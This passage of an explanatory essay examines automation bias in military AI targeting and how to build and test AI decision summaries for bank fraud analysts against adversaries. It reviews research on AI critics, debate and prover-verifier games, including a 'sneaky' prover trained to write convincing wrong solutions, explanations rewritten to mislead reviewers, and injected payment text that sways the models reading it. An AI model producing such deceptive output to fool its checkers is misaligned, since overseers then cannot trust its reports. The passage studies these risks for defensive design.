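The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules. Both accounts could be partly right, because the officers were describing what they did and the army was describing what its rules require. Outsiders have not been able to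 inspect the system or its records.

If the officers' account is right, their check was quick but almost useless. They reasoned that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Checking for women would not help a man whom the system had wrongly linked to Hamas, because it didn't test the link that the army was about to act on.

### How readily soldiers trust a machine

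Keating calls the ship incident a textbook case of automation bias. That may well describe the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it. The term fits less well for the officials who read the report, because they did not know that a machine had drawn the conclusion and trusted it as a colleague's work. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the report had also marked which conclusions came from AI.

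There is little experimental evidence about soldiers themselves. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft. Participants had help from either a human or an AI and could change their answers after seeing the advice.

People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the AI. Those who knew a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves, and descriptions of the adviser as highly competent also affected the results. No lives depended on the answers, and trained personnel may behave differently. But if the pattern holds for them, a short introductory course could make them more likely to overrely on AI.

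Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton, a US business school, found that people using language models spend less and less time examining the results. Some relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

US Army Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its two crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. Between the two incidents, a US F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and a British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

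In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That made some sense for heavy missile attacks, when people would react too slowly. But the main phase of the war involved only nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If a system misclassified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. To spare the Tornado, the operators needed to doubt the symbol on their screen, but they had little time and no easy way to test it.

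### What human approval guarantees

Two days before CNN published its story about the ship, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that involve AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The ship incident supports their warning, because people were involved from the analyst's first question to the aircraft's take-off, but the operation stopped only when officials went back to the underlying intelligence.

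Defenders of human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computerized warning of a US missile launch was false. The system showed only five missiles, when he expected a real attack to involve hundreds, and ground radar did not confirm the launch. Petrov could compare the alarm with evidence from outside the system, but the readers of the ship report had no such evidence in front of them.

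US policy requires human judgment but gives little detail on what it should involve. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers autonomy in weapons, so it does not regulate an analyst who uses a chatbot to write a report. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI are broader. As Schuler summarizes them, they require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and make personnel responsible for using appropriate judgement. It is hard to call a report traceable if it doesn't disclose that its main claim came from a chatbot.

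The use of AI is meanwhile spreading quickly. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* describes Hegseth's January 2026 strategy to give leading AI models to three million military and civilian personnel at every classification level. Officials told CNN that tools and safety standards vary across the government, and Schuler adds that there is no single standard for verifying AI output. Another CNN source said there was "no real guidance" on how having a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

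Existing targeting rules let commanders ask for target vetting, in which specialists check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that this step is optional and that it is unclear whether anybody used it for the targets in Iran. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and recalled that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

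### The case that AI reduces targeting errors

People make fatal targeting mistakes without AI. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer records showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Closer attention to the computer's data might have saved the airliner. Supporters of military AI argue that software does not panic or tire, and Keating, though critical of military AI, accepts that overall errors fall as systems become more automated.

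In the Minab case, a person had spotted the school, but the information sat for years in a system that nobody had connected to the target database. Computers are good at finding such records. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that linking the databases and adding AI would reduce errors, for instance by automatically comparing each target with a public service such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person for review.

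This proposal looks practical because a list of targets is short compared with a queue of security alerts. If the comparison wrongly flagged 2 per cent of 1,000 military targets, people would have to check 20 false warnings, which would be worth the effort to find one school. The comparison would still miss schools that aren't on the map. An enemy could also add a false school to a public map to protect a base, so people should investigate each warning rather than automatically remove the target.

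Used this way, AI looks for reasons not to strike, and a person can check each one. The chatbot that assessed the ship's manifest instead supplied the reason to act. Supporting the first use therefore doesn't mean supporting the second, even if the same model could do both.

A lower error rate also doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes, because AI lets a military strike more targets. The expected number of wrong strikes is

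$$\text{wrong strikes} = \text{number of strikes} \times \text{error rate}$$

Suppose a headquarters without AI can prepare 100 strikes a day and gets 2 per cent wrong, or two a day. If AI halves the error rate but lets the headquarters prepare 1,000 strikes a day, it will get ten wrong each day. Supporters could reply that a faster campaign may end sooner, or that commanders need not use all the extra capacity. Outsiders would need the number and error rate of strikes planned with and without Maven to judge between these arguments, but the Pentagon has not published these figures.

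## How should a summary be built and tested for use against an adversary?

The officials who read the report about the Chinese ship could not see the manifest, the chatbot's part in the analysis, or any doubt about the cargo. A decision summary can show all three if its writer takes the steps below. Some of these steps have experimental support, while others are supported only by examples of what goes wrong without them.

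### Building the summary

The writer starts with the decision and the cost of each mistake. The analyst reviewing the transfer can block it, release it or call the customer, and the bank loses more from a missed theft than from a delayed deposit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that people overrely less when a right answer is worth much more to them than the effort of checking. This supports starting with costs only indirectly, because Vasconcelos and colleagues, for example, changed what people earned for a correct answer, not what the screen showed them about costs.

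Next, the writer decides what the reader can check in the time available. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a useful check has a known chance of exposing an error, and the person doing it can actually carry it out. One way to achieve both is to list everything that must hold and check a few items at random. Suppose an alert makes n factual statements, an intruder has falsified f of them, and the analyst opens the records behind k. The chance of catching at least one false statement is

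$$1 - \binom{n-f}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If one of a summary's eight statements is false, an analyst who checks two at random has a one in four chance of catching it. If the analyst always checks the same two, an intruder who knows this will falsify a different one, and the checks will never catch it. Software that the intruder can't edit should therefore pick the statements to check at random. Confirming every statement still wouldn't settle whether the payment is a theft.

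Each claim should link to its source and give the source's date. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a made-up AI. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, though an adversary can avoid contradictions.

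Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested nine forms of AI help on people checking sentences written by Gemini, Google's model. They focused on 280 sentences that the AI checker was least sure about. People who saw only the checker's search results and selected passages were right 79.3 per cent of the time when the checker's verdict was right, compared with 71.3 per cent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did about as well as people without help (64.0 against 61.5 per cent). People who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict were right 84 to 86 per cent of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

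In a later round, the same pool of people had become better at the task with practice, and showing them the evidence no longer helped. Showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together now made them less accurate than they were with no help. Neither experiment tested the effect of including dates. The argument for including them comes from cases such as Minab, where the imagery was seven years old.

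The writer should also mark sources that an opponent could have written. The age of the payee's account comes from the bank's own records, but anyone with the customer's password can type a payment reference or add a phone. Pandey and Bhujang found that marking log fields as untrusted made a language model somewhat harder to fool, but they didn't test human readers, so the case for doing this for analysts is based only on reasoning.

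Evidence against the recommendation belongs in the summary too, although experiments by Le and colleagues and by Kornowicz gave different results on how much it helps. The support for listing missing evidence, such as a failed search or an unanswered call, comes from examples rather than experiments. The software that runs the searches should list the failed ones, because a language model can omit them and still produce a summary that seems complete.

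Finally, the summary should state when a case is unlike the model's training data. Jain and colleagues show that a similar flag, for low confidence, can improve accuracy. Their AI checker was right about 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, but only 60.5 per cent of the 280 where its confidence was lowest. A majority vote of unaided people was right about 71.3 per cent of those 280. Leaving them to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and to 91.3 per cent when the people also saw the evidence. But low confidence is only a rough sign of unfamiliar data, and a thief using the victim's own phone may produce neither unfamiliar data nor low confidence.

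### Adding a second voice

A bank could also have a second model criticize the summary, or have two models argue for opposite decisions. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI models trained to find faults in computer code. These critics caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but they also reported some that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

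People can sometimes judge work they could not have done as well themselves. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that, in tests on Chinese university entrance mathematics, an AI's answers were right 46.1 per cent of the time. People who critiqued the answers reached 53.1 per cent, and those who critiqued critiques reached 56.3 per cent. But a critique can also narrow the reader's attention. In a feasibility study described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a detailed AI critique covered a broad range of evidence but influenced which issues the human supervisors looked at.

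Irving and colleagues proposed debate between AI systems in 2018, on the theory that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argue for different answers to questions about a story (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). The human judges could not read the story, but software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were real. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025). Carro, Mester and colleagues used debates about little-known scientific and technological developments (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026).

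Each team compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer about half the time. The arrows show accuracy before and after.

| Experiment | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (60% with no help) | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate did better each time, but among the sceptical judges in the COVID-19 experiment its advantage was only 4.7 points and could be due to chance. The debate group in the experiment by Carro and colleagues started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be recovery from an unlucky start. Pooling several judges' separate votes after the debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent, but letting judges discuss the question afterwards added nothing.

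A useful fraud model should be right more than half the time, which makes the comparison less favourable to debate. Going by Rahman and colleagues' detailed figures, judges were right about 84 per cent of the time when the single adviser was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. At those rates, a single adviser would lead to better decisions than debate if it were right more than about 70 per cent of the time. Debate therefore looks most useful when an adversary has already made the model unreliable.

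Presenting opposing arguments can also fail to help. Jain and colleagues showed people two opposing fact-checks of the same sentence. The pair didn't help when the checker's original verdict was right or do harm when it was wrong, and people did significantly worse than with the evidence alone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points to a problem with the theory behind debate. If the listener was unsure, as analysts often are about the cases that reach them, AI models were as persuasive arguing for false claims as for true ones. Falsehoods did relatively worse only when the listener was already confident of the truth.

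A single critique may work as well as a longer debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helped in three of five pairings of AI models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. All the judges were AI models working on code and logic puzzles, so these results only suggest what to test in summaries for people.

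None of these experiments included an adversary who could influence both sides. A provider that supplies both models can train them to overlook the same fault, and text that a thief writes in a payment reference can influence every model that reads it. Two models also can't determine from the bank's records whether the customer ordered the held transfer. The bank's best option is probably one critic from a different supplier that reads only records that someone with the customer's password can't change. The critic would give its strongest objection, such as the payee's six-year-old account in the rewritten alert, and link to the supporting record.

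### Training a model to write for a checker

A model can also learn to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained an OpenAI model on school mathematics with rewards only for correct answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds for each one struggled to judge whether it was correct.

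The team then set up a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a smaller verifier, which judges them. In a "helpful" role, the prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In a "sneaky" role, it earns them for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The team retrains the verifier each round on a mixture that includes the latest attempts to fool it. If h(x) is the helpful prover's correct solution to problem x, and v is the verifier's verdict (1 for accept, 0 for reject), the ideal result is

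$$v(x,h(x)) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad v(x,z) = 0 \text{ for every incorrect solution } z$$

Over the training rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot study behind this result had design flaws. Training that makes honest solutions clearer may therefore also produce a model that is good at misleading people. A bank could use such a model to write misleading explanations for a test.

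Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that making solutions checkable reduced accuracy to about 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. They divided the work between a solver and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solution in checkable form. In tests on a small older model, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for a model trained much as in the original prover-verifier game. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

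Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's answer. This is a much weaker requirement than reporting how the solver reached it, but it is enough for a proof, as it was for the maze. In a fraud alert, though, a translator could keep the recommendation to block and replace the model's real reasons with ones that are easier to check. Both methods also need many problems with known answers, and a bank's known cases soon go out of date.

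### Putting the adversary into the test

Most experiments compare right advice with wrong advice but keep every explanation honest. A test for adversarial use also has to vary whether the explanation is honest. Every alert at the invented bank recommends blocking the payment, so the advice is right if the payment is a theft and wrong if it is genuine.

| | Honest explanation | Manipulated explanation |
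|---|---|---|
| **The payment is a theft** | The payee and the phone are new | An intruder adds that the customer registered the phone in person |
| **The payment is genuine** | The payee is new, and the system lists the phone as new | The vendor blames unusual customer behaviour and omits the phone that its software mislabelled |

One more group should see the model's prediction alone, for comparison. Another should see only the records, to show how well analysts decide without the model.

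The bank should test its own analysts, giving them the same number of seconds per alert as they have at work and roughly the usual share of thefts. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Whoever writes the manipulated explanations should be free to try several versions and keep the one that works best, as a real attacker would. The bank should repeat the test after some months, since practice removed the benefit that Jain and colleagues found.

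### Why trust and agreement mislead

Asking analysts whether they trust the new summary won't show a bank what they do when the system is wrong. Raees and Papangelis explain that someone can trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, or depend on a system she doesn't trust.

Agreement rates are more objective but have a similar weakness. Suppose two analysts each see 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and each accepts 80. One accepts all the right ones, while the other accepts 60 right ones and all 20 wrong ones. Their agreement rates are identical, but the first analyst is right every time and the second only 60 per cent of the time. The rate at which people switch to the AI's answer has the same weakness. Eight of the 22 studies measured agreement, and eight measured switching.

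Scoring right and wrong advice separately exposes the difference. Studies that record a first judgement before people see the advice can go further and leave out cases where the person and the AI already agreed. Two measures then remain:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, corrected by right advice}}{\text{all cases wrong at first with right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right at first, kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all cases right at first with wrong advice}}$$

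For the single adviser in the COVID-19 experiment, these come to 74.7 and 49.3 per cent. When the adviser wrongly contradicted people who had been right, about half of them abandoned the correct answer. A drawback of recording a first judgement is that it is also a cognitive forcing function, so it may itself reduce overreliance. The bank should ask for a first judgement in every group, and should expect worse results at work if analysts don't normally give one.

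### The best decision the information allows

A low score doesn't show whether the analysts did badly or the task was impossible. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision maker who sees the case, the person's own judgement and the AI's recommendation, and always follows whichever of the two has the higher expected payoff. Its average payoff is the benchmark, R. The baseline, R₀, is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better. The difference between them is the most that combining the two could add:

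$$\Delta = R - R_0$$

People can fall short of the benchmark by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate these, Guo and colleagues calculate what the ideal decision maker would earn if it had to follow the AI as often as the real people did when the two disagreed. With Rₘ for that payoff and B for the real people's,

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{\Delta}$$

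They applied this to earlier experiments. In one on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from combining the two, so the experiment was a poor test of teamwork. In another, on law school questions, the original researchers had suggested that explanations didn't help because people relied too much on the AI. People did follow the AI slightly too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases, and telling people to trust the AI less would not fix that.

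An explanation can't raise this benchmark, because the ideal decision maker already has the case and the recommendation, but it can help real people get closer to it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how much information an explanation adds to what is already in people's decisions. It finds that the explanations it examined added little, although the underlying features contained much more. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) suggests designing explanations around the information a signal provides about the outcome, not just about the AI's prediction.

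The benchmark also helps distinguish two kinds of attack. An intruder who rewrites only the explanation leaves R unchanged, so any extra loss comes from misleading the reader. A thief who changes the records can lower R, and rewording the summary cannot recover that loss.

### The bank tests its alert

Suppose the bank tests the original and rewritten alerts from the running example. Each row below covers 200 alerts. Half are thefts, as has been the case since the thieves changed phones. The bank counts a wrongly blocked payment as one unit of cost and a missed theft as five. All the figures are invented.

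| What analysts saw | Thefts missed | Genuine payments blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 15 | 50 | 125 |
| Original alert, honest | 5 | 70 | 95 |
| Original alert, manipulated | 40 | 80 | 280 |
| Rewritten alert, honest | 7 | 35 | 70 |
| Rewritten alert, manipulated | 16 | 42 | 122 |

The first two rows use the acceptance rates from the break-even example, so the original alert again makes analysts less accurate than the score alone. At these costs, it is still the better choice unless adversaries manipulate more than about 16 per cent of its explanations. Even if they manipulate every explanation, the rewritten alert costs slightly less than the score alone.

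Blocking every flagged payment would miss no thefts and stop 100 genuine payments, at a cost of 100. Suppose that analysts with only the records miss 30 thefts and block 20 genuine payments, which costs 170. The baseline is the lower of the two costs, 100, and analysts who see only the score do worse than that. If the ideal decision maker's cost is 40, the rewritten alert achieves half of the possible saving of 60 when no adversary manipulates it. When adversaries manipulate every rewritten alert, the bank would do better to block all flagged payments automatically.

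Splitting the remaining 30 units of avoidable cost by cause shows what to improve. Suppose that analysts with the honest rewritten alert initially disagreed with it in 110 cases, then followed it in 38 of them. An ideal decision maker who followed it in the best 38 cases would bring the cost down to 46. Following the alert too rarely therefore accounts for six of the 30 units, and following it in the wrong cases accounts for 24. The bank should give analysts better ways to tell a theft from a builder's deposit, such as a quicker route to the customer's old phone number, before it tries to change how much they trust the model.

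The test is too small to show how well the rewritten alert performs under attack. Analysts missed 16 of 100 thefts, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 24 per cent. With that uncertainty alone, the cost could be anywhere from 92 to 162, so the alert might be better than blocking everything or worse than the score alone. The real range is wider because decisions by the same analyst tend to be similar. The bank needs to test more analysts as well as more alerts, and most of the extra alerts should be thefts with manipulated explanations, where each mistake costs the most.
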